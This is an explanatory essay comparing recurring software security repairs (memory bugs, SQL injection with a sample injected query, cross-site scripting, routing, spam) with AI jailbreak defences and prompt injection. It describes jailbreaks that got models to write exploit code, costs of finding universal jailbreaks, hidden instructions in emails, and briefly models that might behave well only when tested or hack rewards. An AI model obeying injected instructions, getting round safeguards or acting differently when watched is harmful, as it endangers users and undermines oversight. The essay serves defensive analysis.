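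The quality of the translation matters because a literal one gains little. The tool c2rust turns C into Rust automatically, but it reproduces C's pointers inside `unsafe` code. Wallach shows a program of a few lines that greets the user by name. The c2rust version is much longer and still fails if the user gives no name. A handwritten Rust version is short and safe, and if no name is given, it prints a greeting without one.

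Better translations are difficult in a large program because its parts depend on one another. Making a function safe may require changing the kind of pointer it accepts, and then every function that calls it has to change too. A translator that works on one function at a time may produce pieces that don't fit together, but if it works on the whole program at once, its mistakes may not show up until the end.

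Wallach thinks translating a program is easier than getting evidence that the translation is equivalent to the original. Many old programs have few tests and no written specification, so the code is the only full record of what the program should do, and that record includes its bugs. His example is a C program that checks a password. A long input can overflow into the variable that records whether the password was correct, and the program may then let the user in. Gemini translated the program into Rust without this flaw, so the two programs are not strictly equivalent, but the difference is desirable.

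Differential testing can find such a difference, but somebody has to decide which program is right. Here the answer is obvious, but in other cases a user may rely on the odd behaviour, as people did with the GNU tools that Ubuntu replaced. Testing can also miss differences that don't appear in the output. Comparing finished files would not have revealed the race in Ubuntu's Rust version of `install`.

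Other researchers are working on the checking problem. In *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) describe Intel's large-scale equivalence testing for TRACTOR, along with their translation method. Formal verification could in principle cover all inputs, but someone would have to specify exactly which differences are acceptable.

For now, the pace depends on how quickly people can review and maintain the new code. IFP, a think tank that wants the US to secure 100 million lines of critical code, argues that reviewing translated code already takes more time than producing it. It also doubts that the market will pay for this work, since many essential libraries have few people and little money for security. Their maintainers would have to review and then maintain a large amount of unfamiliar Rust. Maćkowski and Grzelak found that rewrites often introduce new bugs and that some fail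 altogether, so they recommend replacing one part at a time.

AI could speed up the change a lot in well-tested programs with willing maintainers, and less elsewhere. Rebert expects parts of operating system kernels and open-source libraries to remain in C and C++ even in a future "great rewrite". Users of that code will still need patches and mitigations.

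## When recurring repair costs point to a design flaw

Every large system needs repairs, so a long list of patches doesn't show that its design is wrong. Auditors found 113 issues in Ubuntu's new Rust tools, and that is no argument against writing them in Rust. Memory bugs stood out because of the pattern the repairs fell into. That pattern suggests five tests for a design flaw, which are a synthesis from the cases below and not an established standard:

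1. The faults share one root cause, so removing the cause would remove them all.
2. Skilled people keep making the same mistake, so better training is unlikely to be enough.
3. The faults keep their share of the total while spending on them grows.
4. Repairs don't carry over, so fixing one fault does little to prevent the next.
5. Somebody can state exactly what property the system should have, which gives designers something to guarantee.

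A problem may meet all five tests before anyone has an affordable replacement for the design. The system's owners then have a reason to fund research into one, but they still have to keep patching.

### Memory bugs

Memory bugs meet all five tests, though two of the results need qualifying. The root cause is that C and C++ let a program use an address without checking it. The desired property can be stated in one sentence about bounds and lifetime, and it is precise enough to allow proofs that SoftBound and CETS enforce it.

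*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), by a security engineer at Google, shows how even a careful programmer can go wrong. It describes a C function that adds two numbers to find a position in an array of 42 elements. The programmer checks that both numbers and their sum are non-negative, and that the sum is below 42. The check for a negative sum is there because a sum too large for the computer's integer format usually wraps round to a negative number. But the C standard leaves such an overflow undefined, so the compiler may assume it never happens. Without overflow, two non-negative numbers can't have a negative sum, so the widely used compiler gcc deletes that check as redundant. Given the largest possible integer and 2, the compiled program reads memory far outside the array.

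The C standard lists more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour. Kern, like Microsoft's engineers, thinks it is unrealistic to expect developers to reason correctly about the whole program every time they use a pointer.

The steady 70% share at Microsoft is the weakest of the five results, since memory bugs could keep that share by rising and falling with other vulnerabilities. The finding that patches rarely carry over to other bugs also needs a qualification, because mitigations do to some extent. A stack canary, for example, stops overflows that nobody has found yet, as long as they overwrite the canary.

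Most of these tests would have given the same results in 1990, 25 years before Rust's first stable release. It was reasonable then both to patch C programs and to pay people to look for a substitute.

### SQL injection

Many websites keep their data in a database, which they query in a language called SQL. To look up a customer, a carelessly written site builds a command as text and pastes in whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types `7`, the database receives the first of these commands. If the visitor types `7 OR 1=1`, it receives the second:

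```sql
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 7
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 7 OR 1=1
```

Since 1 equals 1 in every row, the second command returns the name of every customer. Other inputs can change or delete data. The root cause of this attack, called SQL injection, is that the program sends the command and the visitor's text as one string.

Some developers try to prevent SQL injection by cleaning the input, for example by removing suspicious characters. CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) calls such techniques brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. They also have to work everywhere a program builds a query, since cleaning the input correctly in one place doesn't protect the others.

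A parameterised query removes the cause by sending the command and the value separately. The command has a question mark where the value belongs, as in `WHERE id = ?`. The database treats the value only as data, so it handles `7 OR 1=1` as a customer number and not as part of the command. MySQL, a popular database, has offered parameterised queries since 2004.

The replacement was cheap and available, yet the bugs continued. The 2024 alert followed a campaign in which criminals used SQL injection in a file-transfer program to attack thousands of organisations. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a yearly ranking by an American non-profit organisation, puts SQL injection second, up from third the year before. Other types of bug have persisted too. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), which covers CISA's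 review of 2024 and 2025, reports that 41.5% of the vulnerabilities CISA lists as known to have been exploited belong to types that have made MITRE's ranking nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames company culture more than technical difficulty.

Culture is part of the reason, but the old way of building queries also still works. A developer in a hurry can paste strings together, and the program will compile and pass its tests. Google removed that option by making its database functions accept only a special type, which Kern calls `TrustedSqlString`, instead of ordinary text. Developers can build a `TrustedSqlString` only from text written in the program's source code, so a program that pastes a visitor's input into a command doesn't compile. Kern writes that the hundreds of applications using these functions have had no reported SQL injection bug in more than a decade.

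A determined programmer could still defeat the design by taking an attacker's text and rebuilding it character by character from approved constants. Kern considers such code too obviously wrong for a trusted developer to write. The design protects against honest mistakes and was not meant to stop a malicious programmer.

### Cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting is a similar mistake in a web page. A site displays text that a visitor wrote, such as a comment, without neutralising a script it contains. The browser of everyone who reads the page then runs that script as if it belonged to the site. *Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) calls these bugs deceptively simple in cause and remedy but surprisingly difficult to prevent in large projects. One difficulty is that the right way to neutralise text depends on where it will appear, because text that is harmless in a paragraph may be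 dangerous inside a link.

Google moved this work from individual developers to shared frameworks, the ready-made code its teams use to build websites. The frameworks' templates neutralise text automatically, and another check keeps untrusted text out of the places where a browser would run it as a script. According to Kern, hundreds of complex applications built this way have together averaged less than one reported bug a year, and Google Photos, which used the frameworks from the start, has never had one. These are Google's own counts and can't include unreported bugs, but they are far too low to be explained by poor reporting alone.

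The cost was modest because one small team of experts maintains the shared code for thousands of developers. This record is also part of why Google expects only a change of language to give it strong assurance against memory bugs. Cross-site scripting remains common outside the companies that have made such an investment, and MITRE ranks it first.

### Internet routing and spam

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. The protocol they use, BGP, has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to some of YouTube's addresses. The announcement leaked to the rest of the world, and for about two hours much of YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan.

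Network engineers have understood this flaw for decades, and they can state most of what they want exactly. Only a network with the address holder's permission should announce a route to those addresses, and nobody should falsify the path an announcement has taken. Signed records of which network may announce which addresses partly enforce the first requirement, and many large networks now reject announcements that contradict them. To enforce the second, engineers published a standard called BGPsec in 2017, under which every network on a path signs the announcement. Hardly anyone uses it because it needs an unbroken chain of participating networks, so the first ones to adopt it would pay for new equipment and get almost no protection.

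Each component that Android's developers wrote in Rust was safer from the day they shipped it, whatever other companies did. Whether someone who switches alone benefits therefore matters more than the cost of the replacement.

Spam is different again. It has a root cause of sorts, because sending email costs almost nothing and anybody can write to anybody. But people want to keep that openness, since it lets a new customer or an old friend get in touch. Nobody can state exactly what counts as spam either. People disagree about which emails are junk, and a filter has to guess from examples. Spammers also adapt to the filters, so developers will probably always have to keep retraining them.

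Continuing to repair spam filters may still be the right policy. A filter trained on past spam catches much of the new spam, so earlier repairs remain useful. Its failures also do little harm, because recipients can delete the spam it misses. The proposed replacements, such as requiring a small fee or some computing time for every message, would burden legitimate senders too, and criminals who send from hijacked computers would pass the burden to the owners. Engineers have had more success with forged sender addresses, a part of the problem they can define exactly. Mail systems can now check whether a message comes from the domain it names.

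The table compares the five problems. In its first five rows, "yes" counts as a sign of a design flaw.

| | Memory bugs | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Internet routing | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One root cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Skilled people keep making the mistake | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| Steady share despite more spending | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
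| Repairs don't carry over | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Exact statement possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Affordable replacement | For new code, since about 2015 | Since 2004 | For sites on suitable frameworks | Only in part | No |

The steady-share test is hard to apply outside memory bugs, because few companies publish comparable figures over many years. Spam differs most clearly from the other cases in lacking an exact statement of what to prevent. Without one, designers have no definite goal to work towards, however annoying the repairs become.

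### "Penetrate and patch" in the 1970s

Military computer experts had much the same argument in the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted computers that could hold secret data while people without full clearance used them. It tested the security of these systems with "tiger teams", who logged in as ordinary users and tried to reach information they had no right to see. Schell (1979) reported in *Computer Security* that in every test he took part in, the team found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

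After a team broke into a Pentagon computer running an operating system called GCOS, an intelligence organisation put substantial effort into fixing basically the same system for its own use. The team easily got round the fixes. When the military also chose GCOS for a command and control system, a longer evaluation found flaws so deep that the evaluators declared the system impossible to secure.

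Multics had a much better design, but the team still broke in. In one case, a user could change a request after the system had checked it but before the system carried it out. Ubuntu's Rust version of `install` had a similar gap half a century later. Honeywell, which sold Multics, corrected every flaw the team had reported. The team then broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had created.

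Schell called this routine the "penetrate and patch treadmill", and several of his objections resemble the five tests. New teams kept finding holes after earlier teams had found all they could. The holes came from oversights in a difficult design problem, not from stupidity, so the people who wrote the fixes were likely to introduce more oversights. Even junior professionals succeeded when asked to break in. The designer also had to find every hole, because an attacker needed only one.

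He worried most that a tiger team would one day fail to break in, and that officials might take this as proof that the system was secure. During the Second World War, the Germans trusted their Enigma cipher machine because they had no evidence that anyone had broken it, while the British were reading their messages.

Schell wanted a security kernel instead, a small core of perhaps ten to twenty short routines plus some hardware, which every program must go through to reach any information. Its designers start from a mathematical model of the access rules and prove that no program outside the kernel, even one written by an enemy, can make the kernel break them. The rest of the operating system can then be full of bugs without leaking secrets. Schell had proposed the idea himself, so he was not a neutral judge. By the time he wrote, the Air Force had ended the project after about $8 million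 of work. A full prototype would have cost about $10 million more over four years.

### Lakatos on repairing theories

Philosophers of science have studied a version of this problem. In a 1970 essay, Imre Lakatos argued that when an observation contradicts a theory, scientists usually keep the theory's central claims and adjust the assumptions around them. He called a research programme progressive if its adjustments predict new facts, some of which observers then confirm, and degenerating if they only explain away each problem after it has turned up.

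In the nineteenth century, Uranus deviated from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where calculations had placed it. Mercury also deviated from its predicted orbit, so Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of the Neptune calculations, proposed another unseen planet near the Sun. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

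In software, a repair that prevents faults nobody has reported yet is the closest thing to a confirmed prediction. The 1988 patch for `fingerd` did not do this, but a database function that rejects ordinary text does, because it prevents bugs in future programs.

Lakatos is less helpful on when to give up. The two unseen planets were equally sensible guesses at the time, and astronomers could tell them apart only by searching. He accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, and he set no deadline for abandoning one. The comparison is also loose, because flawed software can be worth running for decades, whereas a theory that explains nothing new has little use.

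### Redesigns that failed

Hindsight makes redesign look safer than it was, because people remember successes such as Rust and parameterised queries. The security kernel also met most of the five tests but did not succeed, and *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes what happened to it.

Demand for the security kernel looked certain. The Anderson report of 1972 had estimated that the lack of secure shared computers cost $100 million a year, ten times what Schell later said a prototype would cost to finish. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for secure systems, known as the Orange Book, and invited companies to submit products for evaluation. The department's experts expected companies to start in the lower classes and soon move up to the higher ones, which required designs similar to the kernel.

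By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed in the top three classes. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its evaluation that year because the market was too small. IBM built a system for one of these classes, then gave it away to a security consultancy. The department ended up promoting a much lower class. Lipner, who had reviewed drafts of the criteria, finds it hard not to call the result a failure if the aim was a rich supply of highly secure systems. He sees a better case that the programme got ordinary products to include basic security controls, though companies might have added those anyway.

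Besides weak demand, another problem was the rigid way the mathematical model kept secret information from flowing to people without clearance. The Naval Research Laboratory tried an email system that followed the model and found it almost unusable. To make such systems practical, designers had to exempt certain programs from the rules, and each exemption weakened the proof. The designers had precisely stated a property that wasn't quite what users wanted.

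Even the technical achievement is in dispute. On a panel at a 2013 conference, Schell said that the methods of the 1980s had produced bug-free software. *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013), by another panelist, replies that this software was merely too hard to patch, and that its owners protected it with physical security and strict procedures.

Someone applying the five tests in 1979 would probably have backed the kernel, and might later have backed Ada, Cyclone or Vault, none of which displaced C. The history of memory bugs can't confirm the tests, because the tests come largely from that history. A good result on all five is a reason to fund several possible replacements rather than commit to one, and to try them on new work first, as Google did with Rust.

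### Entry points and containment

The other objection to redesign is that layers of imperfect defences may be enough. Jim Babcock, a software developer, separates defences that close entry points, such as memory-safe languages and code review, from defences that limit how far an intrusion spreads, such as address randomisation, guard pages and sandboxes.

The spread matters because an attacker can use one corrupted pointer to corrupt more. Babcock compares this to a chain reaction, and a simple sum shows why the comparison fits. Suppose each corruption gives the attacker R further opportunities on average. A single entry point then leads to

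1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

corruptions in all, as long as R is below 1. If R is 0.5 the total is 2, and if R is 0.9 it is 10. Once R reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the attacker can go on to control the whole program.

Closing entry points leaves fewer places for this process to start, and containment lowers R. If R is above 1, closing half the entry points does little to stop a persistent attacker, who needs only one of the others. A defender has to close nearly all the entry points or get R below 1. Memory-safe languages aim to do the first, and mitigations the second. Babcock concludes that both have helped, because the price of a working exploit has risen. He drew the distinction with AI in mind, but saw no equally good measure of progress for AI.

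In an online debate about AI safety, one participant pointed out that canaries, address randomisation and non-executable memory each have a known bypass, and took this as a sign that the real solution lies elsewhere, for instance in not using C. The participant argued that anyone who thinks these layers combine into a complete defence should explain how each covers the others' gaps. The reply was that layers can still slow attackers down or make failure less likely, and that giving up the flawed technology may not be realistic. The critic agreed that mitigations help, but not that they are enough against a very capable attacker with many places to try.

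The disagreement depends largely on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose three defences each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If any attack that gets past one also gets past the others, one in ten does. The exploits from 2011 and 2012 were closer to the second case, because leaked addresses helped attackers get past both randomisation and non-executable memory.

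Layered defences can be enough when the aim is to make attacks rare and expensive, as Apple's have done for most iPhone owners. They are much less reassuring when a government is targeting a particular journalist, or when a single successful attack on a system would do unacceptable harm.

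## Jailbreaks and the repair of safety training

AI developers also rely on layers of imperfect defences, although some misuse, such as getting help with a biological weapon, could do unacceptable harm even if it succeeded only once. In January 2025, Williams-King and colleagues argued that developers add safety training late and repair it one attack at a time. They predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers found more principled defences. The prediction has been about half right, since testers were still breaking most models in 2026, but the best-defended ones took far more work to break than models had two years earlier.

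### Strong and loose analogies

Williams-King and colleagues draw six analogies between AI safety and computer security. The most useful one for jailbreaks compares the search for them to the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers find before the software's maker does. In both cases the outcome depends on the resources each side needs. When they wrote, bloggers were maintaining lists of working jailbreaks, and a comparison of nine attacks and four defences had found the defences "generally ineffective". They conclude that a defender can't stay ahead while new attacks take far fewer resources than new defences, and usually needs a large investment up front to change that. People can test this claim by measuring how much work a jailbreak takes.

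The comparison of prompt injection with memory corruption is also strong, because both let an outsider's data act as instructions. It fits jailbreaks less well, because a user is entitled to give a model instructions and the difficulty is deciding which ones the model should refuse.

The comparison between safety training and internet routing is only partly convincing. Engineers added security late in both cases and left gaps. But routing stays insecure largely because thousands of networks would have to change together, whereas a developer can redesign its own model without anyone else's agreement. Williams-King and colleagues also accept that engineers can build a secure layer on top of an insecure network, so a late addition can sometimes work.

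Another analogy comes from malicious software, which often checks whether it is running on a security analyst's test machine and behaves harmlessly if it is. A model might likewise behave well only when it recognises a test. The warning is sound, but criminals write such checks deliberately, whereas a model would have to learn this behaviour in training.

The comparison between reward hacking and false routing announcements is the loosest, because signatures can expose a network that announces a route it has no right to but can't certify that a model did what its developers meant.

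Finally, Williams-King and colleagues argue that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods, meaning mathematical guarantees of safety. They cite a 400,000-line NASA program, on which the agency spent about $30 million a year to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines. That is about four bugs in total, compared with at least 6,000 at the rate they give for ordinary professional code. The example shows how much careful engineering can achieve, but they don't attribute the result to mathematical proof.

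### Altered images and shallow refusals

AI researchers had already been through one long contest of this kind, over image classifiers, which are models that label pictures, for example as "dog" or "muffin". Attackers learned to alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier changes its answer. Researchers proposed many defences, but others broke them soon after publication with attacks designed for each one. Williams-King and colleagues report that some 9,000 papers produced no satisfactory long-term defence, a figure they take from a talk by Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on such attacks.

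The record is discouraging partly because it shows that designers can miss even an exactly stated goal. Researchers wanted the label to stay the same if no pixel changed by more than a set amount. However, Carlini suggested that they had made the problem too hard by letting attackers see the classifier's weights. The companies behind many leading language models keep the weights secret, but he still thought that language models might be even harder to secure.

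*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) suggested why safety training in particular was so fragile. It compared language models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed which tokens (words or pieces of words) a model chose at the very start of a reply. A reply that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, so this was enough to make a model look safe in ordinary use. But the model had learned little about how to recover if a reply began badly.

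Qi and colleagues then trained models on examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then changes to a refusal. This made the models more resistant to several kinds of attack. It was still a repair to safety training, but it addressed a weakness those attacks shared, which is more than Williams-King and colleagues expected of such repairs.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In the same month as the prediction, researchers at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a defence that does not depend on the main model refusing. It adds smaller AI models, called classifiers. One checks the user's request, and another checks the reply as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. To train them, the researchers started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should allow and block. It allows explaining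 high-school chemistry, for example, but not helping somebody acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of allowed and blocked conversations, and the classifiers were trained on these.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most harmful questions in a field. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to have succeeded, but the cause was an ordinary programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier was triggered.

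The early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Sharma and colleagues built another, which did not go through the 3,000 hours of testing. The later version blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused about one more ordinary request in every 260 and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. That overhead is high by the standards of the software industry, where Szekeres and colleagues found that companies seldom adopted defences with an overhead above roughly 10%.

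*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a year later that this design had serious vulnerabilities. Paid testers had found four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours each on average. This was partly because one classifier judged the request and another judged the reply, and each could look harmless without the other. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with one classifier that read both together, which was safer but used 50% more compute.

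They then reduced the computation needed by using a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. They estimate that a probe for a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes roughly the most suspicious 5.5% to a slower classifier. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is one that produced detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

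| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in paid testing | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
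| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is impressive. The table gives it relative to the older defence, not the main model, but if the older defence added about 24% to the main model's computing, as in the first paper, the final one adds less than 1%.

The gain in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about one time in nine. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. But Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding one, but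 a different group might have found one.

The probe also improved accuracy. It complemented the classifier better than a second classifier did, because layers protect best when they fail independently and the probe's measured mistakes were less similar to the classifier's.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

These tests all come from Anthropic, which sells the protected models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested many developers' systems and found universal jailbreaks in every one it had examined by late 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the Institute's experts needed ten minutes to break one leading model's defences against biological misuse, using a method that was already public. For another model, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new method. The Institute expects that a novice would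 take far longer.

The improvement was uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the Institute, reported that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful material. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can switch off any classifiers surrounding an open-weight model, and the developer can't repair copies it no longer controls.

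More capable models weren't much safer either. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Resistance seemed to depend on how much effort a developer had put into its defences.

By 2026, some developers' models were far more expensive to jailbreak than others. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, built a toolkit that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques. It estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results for four leading models in July. Finding an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal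 jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict the Institute's record of breaking everything it has tested, because FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort. It says that expertise multiplied the number of successful attacks on some models by about ten. Earlier in 2026, the Institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking whether the update worked.

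Whether the prediction held depends on what counts as winning. Attackers could still find jailbreaks in 2026, but doing so took more effort than before on the best-defended models. The more successful developers invested heavily up front, much as Williams-King and colleagues advised. But their defences don't come with proofs or estimated limits on the chance of harm, as the principled defences those researchers had in mind would.

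### The repair of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

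Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same things, and argued that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

Williams-King and colleagues criticised this routine. Anthropic doesn't expect it to end, since it thinks making any model immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible. It compares jailbreaks to the vulnerabilities that all software has, but adds that software bugs are generally easier to find and patch.

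The episode also shows that some of the burden has fallen on users with harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average at launch, sometimes by harmless requests. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that the earlier classifiers refused, since a session contains many requests and Fable's safeguards cover more topics. But hacking is harder to police than chemical weapons, because people who defend software also need to find its flaws. Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably innocent, to leave a margin for error.

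Anthropic has since reduced these false alarms. For biology, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe legitimate uses in detail. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which followed in September, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks and the five tests

Memory bugs met all five tests for a design flaw. Jailbreaks clearly meet only one.

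Jailbreaks may share a root cause, but nobody has identified it as precisely as they have identified the missing checks behind memory bugs in C. Safety training teaches a model from examples, which can't cover everything that users might write. The shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues found were one consequence. Classifiers also learn from examples and have gaps, so learning from examples may be the common cause. But developers can't simply remove it, because the model learned everything useful it can do that way.

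The test about skilled people has the clearest result. Large, well-funded teams built the systems that the Institute broke, so training engineers better probably won't solve the problem.

Jailbreaks have no statistic equivalent to the steady 70% share of Microsoft's vulnerabilities that were memory-safety bugs. The closest measure is the effort experts need to find a jailbreak, which has risen where developers invested in defences.

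Repairs can also stop some jailbreaks they weren't designed for. The new classifier for Fable 5 targeted a single technique, but the first Constitutional Classifiers blocked most of a set of attacks they had not been trained on. In that respect they resemble a stack canary, which can detect buffer overflows caused by bugs that nobody has found yet.

Jailbreaks differ most from memory bugs on the last test, an exact statement of what the system should do. A constitution is a list of categories in ordinary language, and somebody has to judge each case. The same request to find flaws in a program may come from its owner or from a thief. People don't even agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed one shortly after Fable 5's launch and that Anthropic denied it was real. The industry has no common scale for the severity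 of jailbreaks, so Anthropic is now working on one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

On these tests, jailbreaks look more like spam than memory bugs, but a successful jailbreak could help somebody make a weapon. The case for a new design therefore depends more on how bad a failure could be than on the pattern of repairs.

### Rising effort and the history of mitigations

Jailbreaks now take more effort, and the defences add less overhead. This shows that the defences are worth using, but not whether a better design is possible. C programs went through the same stage. Mitigations with little overhead made exploits much harder to build, yet Google still did better by writing new code in other languages.

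Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology so that everyone can use it. The dangerous abilities are still in Fable, much as a buffer overflow is still in a C program that has a stack canary.

The closest equivalent to removing the bug would be to keep a model from learning dangerous material. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that leaving certain harmful sources out of training can do this while preserving harmless abilities, though it is unclear how precisely the method works. It might help most with open-weight models, whose other defences are easy to remove. It is less promising for hacking, where the dangerous and useful skills are largely the same.

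Developers of hosted models have an advantage over the makers of C programs. They can update the model for every user at once, whereas a patch for a phone or a router may arrive late or never. They can also look for signs of misuse in past conversations and ban the people responsible.

Attackers also have the advantage of being able to choose which model to break. Someone who wants to break into a particular phone has to defeat that phone's defences, but someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models and use the easiest. In July 2026 the relevant price for that person was $58, or less if an open-weight model was good enough.

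Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still give governments and companies time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, since other developers usually need a while to catch up. The Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Its length depends mainly on how soon a developer with weaker safeguards releases an equally capable model.

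## Prompt injection and designs that separate instructions from data

Attackers who use prompt injection can't choose the weakest model, because the victim has already chosen which one to use. A company that makes its own assistant safer therefore protects its users straight away, as Android's developers did when they switched to Rust.

Prompt injection is the AI failure that most resembles a memory bug. A model reads instructions and data as one stream of tokens, so someone who should only be able to supply data can change what the machine does, as in a buffer overflow. Language designers eventually found a way to rule this out for memory bugs, but researchers have found something similar for prompt injection only in the program around the model.

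### The missing equivalent of a parameterised query

*Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), by Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at, traces the confusion of data with commands through several decades of technology. The American telephone network once controlled its equipment with a 2600-hertz tone sent over the same lines as customers' voices, so a customer who blew the right whistle could send control signals. Buffer overflows, SQL injection and cross-site scripting exploit the same confusion in computers, and CERT.at presents prompt injection as the latest example.

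The best remedy for buffer overflows is a memory-safe language, and the best for SQL injection is the parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. But a model's instructions and its data can both be ordinary English, and CERT.at had not seen "the equivalent of an SQL prepared statement" for models. Filtering is also harder, because almost any sentence can act as an instruction.

People can make the same mistake. CERT.at recalls a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted somebody to check whether the email was genuine, but the secretary followed its instructions.

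Six days later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking such comparisons too far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, points out that a database handles commands and values differently, so it can keep them apart whatever a visitor types. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Training can make it less likely to obey instructions in an email, but it has no internal boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

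David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using powers the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that nobody can fully repair a model, so designers should limit what a deceived model can do. One rule he recommends is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more power than that person. A stranger can't delete a user's files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to delete them while it reads a stranger's email. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

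His claim that websites now rarely suffer from SQL injection is a little too optimistic, as the flaw still came second in MITRE's 2025 ranking. Some developers would probably also fail to apply a complete fix for prompt injection, so limiting the damage would make sense even if one existed.

### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Developers have nevertheless made models much harder to deceive. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of text by priority. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the company that built the application, then the user's. Anything a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, comes last. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it is compatible with the higher ones.

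Taken literally, this rule doesn't stop every harmful instruction. If a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, a hidden instruction to send a copy to a stranger doesn't contradict the request. To stop it, a higher-ranking instruction has to forbid it, or the model has to work out that the user would object.

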